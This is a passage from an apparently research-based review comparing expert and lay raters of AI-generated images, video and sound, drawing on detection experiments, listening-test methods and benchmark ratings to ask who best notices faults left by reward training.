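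4. Record exposure to AI output and attitude to it. Ask how often each rater sees, hears or uses generated media, whether they have worked for a company that makes it, and how they feel about it. Ask after the ratings, so that the questions don't set people looking for signs of AI. A keen user of image generators may spot waxy skin faster than a painter who avoids them, and an expert who resents AI work may mark it down whatever its quality. Neither answer should disqualify a rater, but the analyst can check whether the verdict depends on it.

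ITU recommends that listeners get to know the faults before a test, preferably in small groups where they can discuss them, and notes that this training can turn some people with little initial ability into experts for that test. If a study trains only its experts, any difference between them and the other raters could come from their profession or from the training.

Repeatability matters especially for generated songs because raters have no original to compare them with. In a mailing-list post, *MUSHRA test with open reference; and then without open reference*, Digby reports that marks were less consistent in a test without an original than in earlier MUSHRA tests. Digby adds that an ITU standard recommends using expert listeners when marks vary widely. Repeatability is harder to check in app votes. Rapidata's voters cast about 15 votes each on average, which is too few to judge any one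 person's consistency, so duplicate questions could only measure the consistency of the crowd as a whole.

### Time and cost

Most published figures for collecting ratings give the time taken rather than the price. Xu and colleagues needed two months to collect their annotations, while Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen collected two million votes in a few days. FORCE Technology, a Danish testing company, offers MUSHRA results in three working days from a panel it has trained itself, according to its leaflet *ITU-R BS.1534-3*. Such a panel has practice in listening tests, a different skill from mixing or performing music.

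BS.1116 recommends listening sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, each with no more than 10 to 15 trials, and rests at least as long between them. At that pace, 60 trials take four to six sessions, or roughly two and a half to five and a half hours per listener including rests, and about 50 to 110 hours for a panel of 20. A detection test with 20 pairs adds two sessions per listener for each fault, so it helps to decide which faults matter before recruiting anyone.

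## Testing whether artists and photographers see more than crowdworkers

*Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024), the best-documented comparison of artists with crowdworkers, tested how well people can tell human art from AI-generated images. The artists did much better than the crowdworkers, which suggests that they see things in generated pictures that most people miss. But recognising an AI image is a different task from noticing the damage that reward training does.

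Fifty-three artists supplied 280 works in seven styles: anime, cartoon, fantasy, oil or acrylic, photography, sketch and watercolour. To get comparable AI images, Ha and colleagues used software to caption some of these works, then gave the captions to five generators as prompts, producing 350 images. They removed signatures from the human works and made all the pictures square, so that raters could not use signatures or shape to tell which images were AI-generated.

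Three groups took the same survey:

- 177 crowdworkers from Prolific, seven of whom were part-time artists and none full-time;
- 3,803 professional artists who volunteered through social media;
- 13 well-known professional artists whom the research team knew to be experienced at spotting AI images (called "specialists" below).

Each person saw 20 images, one at a time, and rated each on a five-point scale from "human art (very confident)" to "AI-generated (very confident)". Ha and colleagues ignored "not sure" answers and any image the person had seen before.

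### Accuracy and d′

The crowdworkers were right 59% of the time, the volunteer artists 75% and the specialists 83%. Accuracy can mislead because it depends partly on how readily people call a picture AI-generated. Someone who labels every picture AI-generated will be right about all the AI images and wrong about all the human-made ones.

The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") separates the ability to tell two classes apart from a leaning towards one answer. Here, a hit is an AI image that the viewer calls AI, and a false alarm is a human work that the viewer calls AI. The theory behind d′ assumes that every picture gives the viewer a stronger or weaker impression of being AI-made. These impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for AI images and one for human art, and the viewer answers "AI" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. The distance between the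 centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A lower threshold raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged. A rater who guesses has a d′ of 0.

The specialists recognised 85.37% of the AI images and wrongly accused 20.78% of the human works. Their d′ is therefore 1.05 − (−0.81), or about 1.9. The same calculation for each group gives:

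| Group | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | Expected accuracy side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 59.3% | 40.8% | 59.2% | 0.5 | 63% |
| Volunteer artists | 74.6% | 23.5% | 75.3% | 1.4 | 84% |
| Specialists | 85.4% | 20.8% | 83.0% | 1.9 | 91% |

The last column uses the same theory to convert each group's d′ into a prediction of how often that group would pick out the AI image if it appeared beside a human work. Nobody ran that pairwise test.

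A hypothetical viewer who labels 90% of AI images as AI, but also 80% of human works, would have a higher hit rate than the specialists but a d′ of only 0.44, slightly below the crowdworkers'. A greater tendency to label images as AI doesn't explain the artists' results, because both groups of artists had more hits and fewer false alarms than the crowdworkers.

The gap between crowdworkers and volunteer artists is far too large to be due to chance, given thousands of judgements from each group. The specialists' figures are less certain because they seem to come from far fewer judgements. Their published percentages exactly fit a total of 200, with 18 errors on 123 AI images and 16 on 77 human works. If those judgements are independent, the margin of error on the specialists' d′ is about ±0.4, so their lead of 0.5 over the other artists is only just larger than chance would explain.

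### What the artists looked at

Volunteer artists found anime, cartoon and fantasy pictures the easiest to judge, and said they relied mainly on consistency. The most frequent words in their comments on anime were "hands", "hair", "details", "eyes" and "lines". In fantasy pictures, they noticed armour and symbols that should have been symmetrical but weren't.

Ha and colleagues then asked the specialists to explain the faults in six AI images that had fooled many of the volunteer artists. Their explanations drew on knowledge of how people make pictures:

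- **Mixed media.** A sketch combined marks typical of pencil and of charcoal, with an odd halo where they met. In a roughly painted oil, the moon was a perfect circle that looked digital.
- **Physically impossible paint.** Watercolour is transparent, so a painter cannot lay white quills over a dark background as one image showed. Another had white highlights on top of a dark area, although watercolourists leave white areas unpainted.
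- **Careless detail.** The reflections in a person's two eyes didn't match, and the ends of the hair flowed against the rest of it.
- **Surfaces that were "too clean".** White paint met a blue background without the roughness of the surrounding brushwork. The specialists said more generally that AI images look too clean and too evenly detailed.

The last of these is closest to the waxy texture that reward training can produce. The impossible watercolour is a clearer example of what training in a craft adds, because a viewer who has never painted has no reason to find white quills suspicious. But that also means the viewer may not care about them.

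Experience with particular generators probably matters in addition to craft. The next table shows the share of AI images that each group recognised. The website CivitAI hosts versions of the open generator Stable Diffusion XL adapted to particular styles.

| Generator | Crowdworkers | Volunteer artists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivitAI models | 67% | 84% | 90% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 68% | 84% | 96% |
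| DALL-E 3 | 61% | 68% | 87% |
| Midjourney 6 | 50% | 62% | 87% |
| Adobe Firefly | 51% | 75% | 65% |

On Firefly images the specialists did worse than the volunteer artists. Ha and colleagues suggest that the specialists had learned the typical irregularities of popular generators and weren't yet used to the newer Firefly. The specialists' large lead on Midjourney fits this explanation. But they gave only 23 answers on Firefly images, 15 of them correct. People with the volunteers' true success rate would do that badly nearly one time in five, so the reversal may be chance. If the explanation is right, a specialist's advantage can disappear when a new generator comes out, whereas knowledge of how watercolour behaves should last longer.

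### How far the result applies to reward training

The generators in this comparison date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones make fewer obvious mistakes. The exact accuracies are therefore out of date, although artists may still have an advantage.

The choice of participants probably widened the gap. Artists who volunteer for a survey about AI art are likely to be more interested in the subject, and perhaps more confident of spotting it, than artists in general. The research team chose the specialists because they were already known for this skill, so their score is weak evidence of how well the average professional would do.

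Dropping the "not sure" answers has a less predictable effect on the comparison. It removes the images that people found hardest, which raises everyone's accuracy. If the crowdworkers were unsure more often, as their lower confidence suggests, their accuracy rose the most, and the true gap between the groups is wider than the published one.

The artists also spent longer on the pictures. Crowdworkers averaged eight minutes on the whole survey, or at most 24 seconds per image. Some of the artists' lead may therefore come from effort, and paying lay raters to spend more time costs less than hiring trained professionals.

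The main limit is the task, because viewers can recognise AI work by a familiar style without seeing any fault in it. Hive, a commercial program that classifies images by statistical patterns, was 98% accurate on the same pictures and never classified a human artist's work as AI-made, but it is not a tool for judging faults such as waxy skin. A picture can also be obviously AI-made both before and after reward training, so a rater who labels both versions correctly has not shown that they can see what the training changed. Ha and colleagues tested finished generators, so their results cannot show whether artists would notice that change. The specialists also mistook some human artists' errors for signs of AI, which matters when judging whether experts are fair.

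Few published results concern photographers. On photographs, the volunteer artists were 76% accurate and the crowdworkers 63%. The artists' 13-point lead was smaller than on cartoons (19 points) but larger than on oil and acrylic paintings (9 points). The artists worked in many media, so a panel of only photographers might do better.

### A test with the obvious faults removed

Artists had a smaller advantage in a larger but less controlled test. In late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 24 by humans and 26 by AI, and asked which were which. The organiser had rejected AI images with garbled text, misshapen hands or similar deformities. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the answers of all 11,123 participants.

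| Familiarity with human art | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basically none | 1,512 | 59.0% |
| Occasional reading or museum visits | 5,142 | 60.1% |
| Regular; may be an amateur artist | 2,074 | 63.1% |
| Job or greatest passion | 379 | 66.9% |

*The table covers people who named a favourite picture and also judged it.*

If people in the top and bottom rows favoured neither answer, their d′ values would be about 0.5 and 0.9. This gap of 0.4 is less than half the gap Ha and colleagues found between crowdworkers and volunteer artists. One likely reason is that the organiser had removed the faults artists are best at finding. Another is that "greatest passion" includes keen amateurs. In Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, professional artists scored 66%, and those who also hated AI art scored 68%.

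Chen and colleagues also report that accuracy varied slightly with how participants judged the art. It was about 62% for those who mainly looked for small errors or telltale textures, and 59% for those who assumed that good or creative art must be made by a human.

The blog also prints a digital artist's criticism of *Ancient Gate*, an AI picture of a ruined gateway that the organiser especially liked. The artist complained that the details had no logic. Disks that should have matched differed in size and colour, one column had a door and the other didn't, and a row of arches trailed off. According to Chen and colleagues, only 9% of the people who didn't choose this picture as their favourite thought a human had made it. Most lay viewers evidently knew that it was AI-made, so the artist's advantage may have been in explaining what was wrong with it. Such an explanation would still help a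 developer know which fault to fix.

### How viewing time and the type of fault affect lay viewers

What lay viewers notice also varies greatly with the picture and the time they have. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports a web experiment in which 165 people were only 54% accurate on a deliberately difficult set of Midjourney pictures and real photographs, taking an average of 7.3 seconds per picture.

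Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, ran a much larger experiment through a public website, with 50,444 participants, including 37,568 in the main phase. Participants judged 149 real photographs and 450 AI-generated images, which the researchers had chosen from more than 3,000 for their realism. Excluding images that more than 90% of people got right, participants were 76% accurate on AI images and 74% on real ones.

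After a participant's first five images, the website randomly limited how long each further image stayed on screen. Longer viewing helped, especially with AI images:

| Viewing time | Accuracy on AI images |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% |
| 5 seconds | 77% |
| 10 seconds | 80% |
| 20 seconds | 82% |

Unlimited time brought no further gain on average. Most of the crowdworkers tested by Ha and colleagues probably had nearly as much time as they could use, so haste is unlikely to explain the whole gap between them and the artists. Haste could matter much more in app-based voting, since the voters in Rapidata's benchmark may have looked at each pair of pictures for little more than four seconds.

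Kamali and colleagues recorded which kinds of artefact each of the harder AI images contained. Anatomical faults included odd hands and merged bodies. Stylistic faults included waxy or glossy skin and a staged, cinematic look. Functional faults were objects that couldn't work, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket.

| Artefact in the image | Accuracy at 1 second | Accuracy at 5 seconds | Gain from 1 second to unlimited time |
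|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | 59% | 63% | 11% |
| Stylistic | 60% | 63% | 11% |
| Functional | 55% | 60% | 18% |

Longer viewing helped most with functional faults, presumably because they often appear away from the main subject. These faults appeared in 59% of the hard images, more than any other kind, but only 21% of the participants' comments mentioned them, while 61% mentioned anatomy. The comparison is loose because the comments also covered easier images.

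Lay raters who look at pictures briefly are therefore more likely to miss a bent racket in the background than waxy skin on a face. But many images had several faults, and a picture could mislead most viewers despite a badly drawn hand, an odd table and over-soft skin.

The website did not record participants' training, so the experiment cannot compare experts with other people, but it does show how much ability varies among people who chose to take part. Of those who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or ten of the first ten right, compared with the 1% expected from guessing. A developer who needs accurate raters could find many of them among people with no professional title.

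*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a 30-minute remote lesson for government intelligence analysts, with 50 AI-generated examples and seven real ones. The lesson used Kamali and colleagues' categories of artefact and marked the pictures to show where to look. Afterwards, the analysts were better at telling real images from generated ones. If half an hour of training can do this for people outside the arts, part of the difference between artists and crowdworkers is probably knowledge of what to look for, which a study can teach.

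### Whether people mind what they notice

The evidence so far concerns detection. A reward model learns from preference, and there the evidence on experts is much thinner.

After judging all 50 pictures, participants in the blog test named their favourite. AI-made pictures made up 55.6% of the favourites, slightly more than their share of the set. Chen and colleagues found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human when it was their favourite, after allowing for how they judged other pictures and how others judged that one. The link was just as strong among self-described art experts, at 22.8 points, even though they were better than others at recognising AI images.

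People were only slightly better at telling AI-made pictures from human-made ones when judging their favourites, with d′ 0.16 higher than when others judged the same pictures. But they had a much lower threshold for answering "human" about a picture they loved, so they were 21 points less accurate on AI-made favourites than on other AI images.

People may overlook signs of AI in pictures they like, or they may choose favourites from the pictures they already believe were made by humans. The test cannot separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues found a similar link in an earlier experiment on poems, where participants rated each poem before guessing who wrote it, but that order doesn't settle the question. Either way, when a rating study asks whether a picture has a fault, the answer may partly reflect how much the rater likes the picture.

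Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, examined more directly how faults relate to preference. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images from 14 open generators. For each pair, they said which image was better overall and which was better on six separate attributes:

- aesthetic quality
- freedom from artefacts
- correct anatomy
- correct arrangement of the scene
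- presence of the requested objects
- style

The overall verdict correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, and aesthetic quality had one of the strongest correlations. These raters therefore tended to prefer the image they thought had fewer artefacts. This fits the idea that people mind artefacts once they notice them, at least when asked about them explicitly.

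The correlations don't show that artefacts caused the preferences. The same person gave all seven answers about a pair, so a general liking for one image could have raised all its marks. A picture with fewer artefacts may also have had better colour or composition. Each pair had only one rater, so we can't tell from the data whether a second person would have seen the same faults.

AI researchers are neither artists nor typical lay raters. Parthasarathy and colleagues compared some of the researchers' ratings with those of college students and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the attribute. The two groups seem to judge these qualities fairly similarly, but the comparison doesn't show whether professional artists would too.

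*Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared artists and laypeople who used an image generator to copy a given picture and to make something different from it. After each attempt, they picked one of four variants. The artists' final images were better suited to both tasks, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they chose among the four (p = 0.71). The study judged these choices by CLIP similarity, an automatic score of how similar two pictures are in content. This score probably wouldn't register slightly waxy skin, so the artists may have avoided faults that it missed.

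Artists are therefore clearly better than lay raters at detecting AI images, but no experiment described here shows whether they also give a known artefact more weight.

### Photographers and film-makers as judges

More researchers now hire professionals to judge generated images and video, but usually without a lay panel for comparison. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), which tests AI models as judges of images, had 15 people with professional experience in photography, AI images and image quality label pictures on a 4K monitor. They chose from 38 detailed categories, and at least three other experts reviewed each label. The work paid about $10 an hour, or some $15,000 in total. Ha and colleagues paid their crowdworkers $12 an hour, so the expert work in these studies did not pay more than the crowdwork.

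In video, *WanPE* (2026) had 60 people from screenwriting, directing, cinematography and related fields compare pairs of clips without knowing which system had made them. All the human annotators in *Beyond Coherence* (2026), which concerns editing across several shots, had at least three years of practical film-making experience. On average, more than 70% of them chose the same answer on each aspect of the editing. That is a fair amount of agreement, but lay viewers might have agreed just as often.

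*How Do Professional Editors Evaluate the Editing Quality of AI-Generated Cinematic Video* (Law, Li and Narechania, 2026) gives the fullest account of what professionals notice. Six video editors wrote free-form criticisms of 70 AI-generated advertisements and then discussed them in hour-long interviews. Their remarks fell into six groups: the progress of the story, the match between sound and picture, composition and graphics, continuity between shots, the message and brand, and rhythm. Most of these groups concern how the shots fit together over time, which a rater who looks only at single frames would miss.

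Law and colleagues start by observing that people who watch many AI-generated advertisements often sense that the editing is subtly wrong but struggle to say why. If so, editors, like the artist who criticised *Ancient Gate*, can name a fault that other people only feel. The researchers didn't test this, since no lay viewers judged the 70 advertisements.

The one comparison of rater groups in this area is between two groups of lay raters, crowdworkers and people recruited by a laboratory, and includes no film professionals. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, call the crowdworkers "professional annotators". They report that the laboratory's recruits did poorly at first, mainly because they interpreted the criteria in their own ways, but gave results comparable to the crowdworkers' after receiving detailed guidelines and examples.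 Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 89 papers on video generation and found only eight in which researchers trained the raters they had recruited, and two that used agreement between raters as a check on quality.

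## Testing whether musicians and sound engineers hear more than lay listeners

Audio researchers have often asked trained and untrained listeners to judge the quality of the same recordings, but such comparisons are still rare for generated images. In older experiments on loudspeakers and damaged recordings, the two groups mostly had the same preferences, but trained listeners gave lower scores and contradicted themselves less. Ratings of generated sound show more disagreement, although very few experts contributed to them.

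### Loudspeakers

The largest of the older comparisons is *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners* (2003), by Olive, a researcher at the audio company Harman. Twelve trained and 256 untrained listeners rated the same four loudspeakers. The untrained listeners were audio retailers, professional audio reviewers, marketing and sales staff, and college students. In a later blog post, *Part 1- Do Untrained Listeners Prefer the Same Loudspeakers as Trained Listeners?* (2008), Olive explains that the tests were double-blind and that a machine moved each loudspeaker into the same position so the room would affect all four equally.

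All the groups ranked the loudspeakers in essentially the same order. The trained listeners gave lower marks and, according to an earlier report on 199 of the listeners, published under the same title, tended to use the lower half of the scale. The favourites were the loudspeakers with the flattest frequency response, meaning those that reproduced bass, middle and treble most evenly. Untrained listeners therefore preferred the most neutral sound, unlike the viewers who preferred boosted colour. But no two of the four loudspeakers differed only in having slightly more bass or treble, so the test could not show whether listeners would have liked a small boost.

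The groups differed most in consistency. Olive calculated an F-statistic for each listener, which works much like the ITU's discrimination measure and is high for someone who separates the loudspeakers clearly and consistently. Olive's second post, *Part 2* (2008), gives each untrained group's average as a share of the trained panel's:

| Group | F, relative to trained listeners |
|---|---|
| Audio retailers | 35% |
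| Professional audio reviewers | 20% |
| Marketing and sales staff | 10% |
| College students | 4% |

The students gave all four loudspeakers similar and very high marks. The reviewers' result is more surprising, since reviewers judge sound professionally. The trained panel had practised with software that adds distortions to music, teaches listeners to identify and rate them, and measures their performance. That practice seems to have mattered more than a career in audio. Olive's study had no separate group of musicians or sound engineers, so it doesn't show how they would have compared.

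According to Olive, some researchers have found that one trained listener is statistically equivalent to eight or more untrained ones. Because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, an untrained listener's ratings would vary about 2.8 times (√8) as widely as a trained listener's. Hiring eight times as many lay listeners would make up for this extra variation, but not for faults they can't hear.

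### Strictness or better hearing

The faults left by codecs, programs that shrink audio files by discarding detail, resemble those of generators more than loudspeaker faults do. Schinkel-Bielefeld, Lotze and Nagel (2013), in *Audio quality evaluation by experienced and inexperienced listeners*, ran MUSHRA tests of five codecs with 13 experienced and 11 inexperienced listeners. The inexperienced listeners gave consistently higher marks to everything except the hidden original, but the two groups rarely ranked the codecs differently. The inexperienced listeners' average marks were also less certain for poor-quality sound.

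Schinkel-Bielefeld's web page *audio quality assessment* says that the inexperienced listeners' marks were at least 10% higher, but that a z-transform could map one group's marks onto the other's. This calculation removes differences in average and spread:

z = (mark − group's average mark) / standard deviation of the group's marks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts give three codecs 40, 60 and 80, and lay listeners give them 64, 76 and 88. After standardising within each group, both sets of scores become −1, 0 and 1, so the groups seem to have the same opinion and to differ only in how they use the scale.

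However, a difference in hearing could produce the same marks. Compared with a score of 100 for a perfect copy, the experts took off 60, 40 and 20 points for the faults, and the lay listeners took off 36, 24 and 12. Listeners who were just as strict as the experts but heard every fault at 60% of its strength would make the same deductions as the lay listeners. A z-transform therefore cannot show whether lay listeners are more lenient or hear less.

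The experienced listeners set more than twice as many loops to repeat short passages, and switched between codecs more often. They also spent longer than the other listeners on the high-quality codecs, where faults are hardest to find. This suggests that they were not merely harder to please, which would have given them no reason to search so carefully. In a later paper, Schinkel-Bielefeld reports that learning to set loops makes listeners better at hearing artefacts, and that people who loop different passages may give significantly different marks.

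Part of the experts' advantage is a technique that others can learn. *Training listeners for multi-channel audio quality evaluation in MUSHRA* (2016) presents a course that teaches listeners to detect coding artefacts, with a focus on loops. It notes that experts concentrate on shorter sections than other listeners do and compare them more with the original. A rating site that only plays clips from start to finish prevents experts from concentrating on short sections, and could make them look no better than anyone else. Nor can experts compare a generated song with an original, because none exists.

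The same web page also describes tests with ordinary German sentences and with German sentences that contained invented words. Listeners tended to be more critical of the ordinary sentences, and experts rated them more reliably. Raters of generated speech should therefore understand what the voice is saying, even if they are judging only the sound.

### Different weights for the same faults

In *Relationships between experienced listener ratings of multichannel audio quality and naïve listener preferences*, Rumsey, Zielinski and colleagues (2005) give the clearest older evidence that the groups also differ in how much weight they give to different kinds of damage. They damaged surround-sound recordings by cutting off part of the frequency range and by mixing the sound down to fewer channels. Experienced listeners rated the quality of the results, and a large number of untrained listeners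 said which they preferred.

A simple formula predicted the untrained listeners' preferences adequately from the experienced listeners' ratings. The prediction improved when the formula used two separate ratings by the experienced listeners, one for timbral fidelity (how well the tone survived) and one for spatial fidelity (how well the placement of sounds survived):

lay preference ≈ a + b × timbral fidelity + c × spatial fidelity

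The weights that best fitted lay preferences differed from those behind the experienced listeners' judgements of overall quality. Two groups can therefore prefer different versions even when they hear the same faults. Suppose that version A scores 60 for tone and 90 for space, and version B scores 80 and 60. With invented weights of 0.7 for tone and 0.3 for space, B has the higher total (74 to 69), but with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, A does (78 to 68).

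The Institute of Sound Recording's *Novel Spatial Audio Scenes* reports preliminary results for classical music in surround sound, which suggest that tonal balance mattered more to trained listeners than to untrained ones. If this holds for generated music, sound engineers would object more than the public to a shrill or muffled song, even if the public also noticed the problem.

In the Blizzard Challenge tests of synthetic speech, described earlier, the listener groups differed in consistency in 2012, but in 2019 it was the speech experts who didn't distinguish one program's speech from recorded speech. This is the opposite of what one would expect if experts were always stricter or always heard more.

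### Synthesised notes and music

Vinay and Lerch (2022), in *Evaluating Generative Audio Systems and Their Metrics*, compared three neural networks that reproduce single musical notes. Listeners heard an original note and rated each network's copy from 0 to 100. Vinay and Lerch kept the answers of 24 of the 77 participants, excluding people who didn't finish or who rated the hidden original below 85 on average.

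The networks DDSP and DiffWave both averaged about 53, while the older NSynth averaged about 29. Listeners who knew more about sound synthesis, by their own account, gave the two better networks lower marks:

| Knowledge of sound synthesis | DDSP | DiffWave |
|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely knowledgeable | 47 | 43 |
| Less knowledgeable | 56 | 59 |

Only the difference on DiffWave was statistically significant (p = 0.006). The two groups also ranked these networks in opposite orders, but the gaps within each group are small, so the reversal may be due to chance. The groups didn't differ significantly on NSynth, which suggests that people don't need special knowledge to dislike a badly reproduced note.

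The most knowledgeable listeners also agreed with one another most closely. Vinay and Lerch measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.9 for the most knowledgeable group, but it was higher for the least knowledgeable (0.7) than for the moderately knowledgeable (0.61). The three groups had only 24 listeners in total, so one or two unusual listeners could change these figures considerably.

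The comparison probably understates the gap between experts and the public. Vinay and Lerch recruited through two academic audio communities, so even the least knowledgeable participants had some connection with audio. The screening also removed people who couldn't reliably pick out the original, and they may have been the least able to hear the faults.

Musical training doesn't always give listeners a clearer preference between generators. In the SymphonyGen test described earlier, the general listeners had the clearer preference. The musically trained listeners may have noticed more strengths and weaknesses in each piece, which then cancelled each other out.

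### Generated sound effects

*TTA-Bench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the first of two larger datasets, covers ten generators that turn a written description into sounds such as rain, traffic or a barking dog. The experts were three women from music schools, and the lay raters were ten people with bachelor's degrees from varied backgrounds. Three people from each group rated every clip from 1 to 10 on quality, enjoyment, usefulness, complexity and match with the description.

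The quality ratings come closest to a test for artefacts, because the instructions told raters to base them on distortion, noise, clarity and balance. The next table gives the average ratings for ordinary prompts, which describe everyday scenes such as a kitchen or a train station, and for unlikely prompts, which describe scenes that combine rare sounds.

| Generator | Ordinary: lay | Ordinary: expert | Unlikely: lay | Unlikely: expert |
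|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM 2 | 5.29 | 6.84 | 5.56 | 5.07 |
| Auffusion | 5.56 | 6.76 | 5.39 | 5.66 |
| Tango 2 | 6.01 | 6.63 | 4.89 | 6.27 |
| Make-An-Audio 2 | 5.40 | 6.63 | 5.06 | 5.81 |
| Tango | 6.00 | 6.49 | 4.88 | 5.85 |
| Make-An-Audio | 5.47 | 5.77 | 5.64 | 5.87 |
| Stable Audio Open | 4.51 | 4.91 | 5.16 | 5.64 |
| AudioGen | 4.82 | 4.35 | 5.44 | 2.86 |
| MAGNeT | 4.06 | 4.30 | 4.87 | 3.40 |
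| AudioLDM | 5.25 | 3.44 | 5.82 | 6.16 |

On the ordinary prompts, the experts ranked AudioLDM 2 first and AudioLDM last, far below the others. The lay raters ranked them sixth and seventh, with almost equal marks. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.588 between the two groups (p = 0.07), where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Recalculating it from the rounded marks in the table gives about 0.63. With only ten generators, a correlation of this size is compatible with almost complete agreement or almost none.

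The experts' marks ranged from 3.44 to 6.84, and the lay raters' from 4.06 to 6.01. The experts' wider spread fits the loudspeaker research, in which trained listeners separated the products more clearly. It is not enough on its own to conclude that the experts heard a serious fault in AudioLDM that lay people missed.

The results on the unlikely prompts count against that conclusion. On those prompts, the same three experts ranked AudioLDM second, and the lay raters ranked it first. The experts ranked AudioLDM 2 eighth, down from first on the ordinary prompts. Neither group's ranking on the ordinary prompts predicts its ranking on the unlikely ones, with rank correlations, calculated from the table, of 0.08 for the experts and −0.09 for the lay raters. The choice of prompts therefore changed the ranking more than the choice of raters did. Some generators may handle unlikely prompts better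 than others, but the marks cannot show a stable difference between what experts and lay listeners hear.

The two groups also disagreed on the unlikely prompts, with a rank correlation of about 0.13. The experts ranked AudioGen last on quality, at 2.86, while the lay raters ranked it fourth, at 5.44. That gap could come from a fault that only experts hear, but checking this would require playing the clips again and asking both groups what faults they hear.

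The experts were not simply stricter. Averaged over the ten generators on ordinary prompts, their marks were lower on three questions and higher on two:

| Question | Lay average | Expert average | Reported rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.30 | 3.88 | 0.86 |
| Complexity | 3.51 | 2.91 | 0.76 |
| Enjoyment | 3.78 | 2.81 | 0.66 |
| Quality | 5.24 | 5.61 | 0.59 |
| Match with description | 5.24 | 6.53 | 0.36 |

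The difference in quality ratings could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that experts value how faithfully a clip matches its description, while other people respond more to novelty and enjoyment. But the experts' higher marks for the match don't show that they care more about it. They may have heard more of the requested sounds in a crowded clip, or interpreted the scale more generously.

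When cleaning the data, Wang and colleagues adjusted the marks of raters who were more than 4 points from the average, which could have hidden real differences. Like the exclusions that the ITU warns against, this adjustment could suppress the mark of the only rater who hears a bad click.

The experts earned 2.25 yuan per clip, only about 22% more than the 1.85 paid to lay raters. That extra cost would have been trivial if the experts had been anywhere near eight times as informative, as some trained listeners reportedly are. But that estimate comes from people trained to take listening tests, which is different from studying music. The faults described in the instructions, such as poor frequency balance, also concern sound engineers more than musicians.

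### A generator before and after preference training

Tango 2 is a version of Tango trained on pairs of preferred and rejected sounds, and the two models have the same number of parameters. In TTA-Bench, expert and lay listeners rated sounds from both models, which gives a rare comparison of a generator before and after preference training.

| Question and prompts | Lay: Tango | Lay: Tango 2 | Expert: Tango | Expert: Tango 2 |
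|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, ordinary | 6.00 | 6.01 | 6.49 | 6.63 |
| Quality, unlikely | 4.88 | 4.89 | 5.85 | 6.27 |
| Enjoyment, ordinary | 4.72 | 4.73 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| Enjoyment, unlikely | 3.62 | 3.53 | 3.04 | 3.99 |
| Match, ordinary | 5.81 | 5.94 | 6.81 | 7.59 |
| Match, unlikely | 4.73 | 5.39 | 6.94 | 7.56 |

With preference training, the experts' quality marks rose slightly and the lay marks hardly moved. If the training had left faults that only experts hear, the experts' marks should have fallen while the lay marks held steady or rose. On the unlikely prompts, the experts also enjoyed Tango 2's output nearly a point more, while the lay raters enjoyed it very slightly less. Experts may sometimes notice improvements, as well as damage, that other people miss.

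These results don't show that preference training avoids artefacts in general. Tango 2 is a finished model, and its developers had good reason to stop training before the output got worse. A test for overoptimisation would also need later checkpoints. An average quality score may hide a new fault if other aspects of the sound improved. The differences in quality scores are small enough that three other experts might have reversed them.

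### A larger set of ratings

For *AudioEval*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 4,200 clips from 24 generators. As in TTA-Bench, three experts and three lay raters scored each clip on the same five questions. The experts had degrees in music performance or music education, and there were nine lay raters in all. Most of the researchers had also worked on TTA-Bench, and the 24 generators include the ten tested there, so the two datasets are not independent evidence.

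This time the lay raters generally gave higher marks, especially for enjoyment, usefulness and match with the description. In TTA-Bench, by contrast, the experts rated the match clearly higher. Strictness about the match evidently depends on the individual raters or how they understood the instructions, and is not a fixed trait of musicians.

The groups agreed fairly well about the generators. Correlations between their average marks for each generator were above 0.66 on every question, but for individual clips they ranged from 0.37 to 0.57. Part of this drop would be expected, because a generator's average covers many clips, which smooths out chance highs and lows, while a clip's mark comes from three people per group.

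Even two groups with identical opinions would not correlate perfectly on single clips:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of expert average × reliability of lay average)

An analyst has to compare raters within each group before they can tell disagreement between the groups from ordinary noise. This comparison gives each group's reliability, which here means the correlation expected between the average ratings of two similar panels of three raters. If reliability were 0.6 for both groups, a true correlation of 1 between the groups would appear as 0.6. An observed correlation of 0.57 could then mean almost complete agreement, while 0.37 would mean a true correlation of about 0.62.

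The experts and lay raters differed in age and in how many clips they rated, as well as in training. The experts were 40.7 years old on average, while the lay raters were between 20 and 26. Each expert rated all 4,200 clips, while the average lay rater rated about 1,400. By the end, even the lay raters had heard far more generated sound than most people, which may have made them more sensitive to its faults. Age and practice could each account for some of the difference attributed to expertise.

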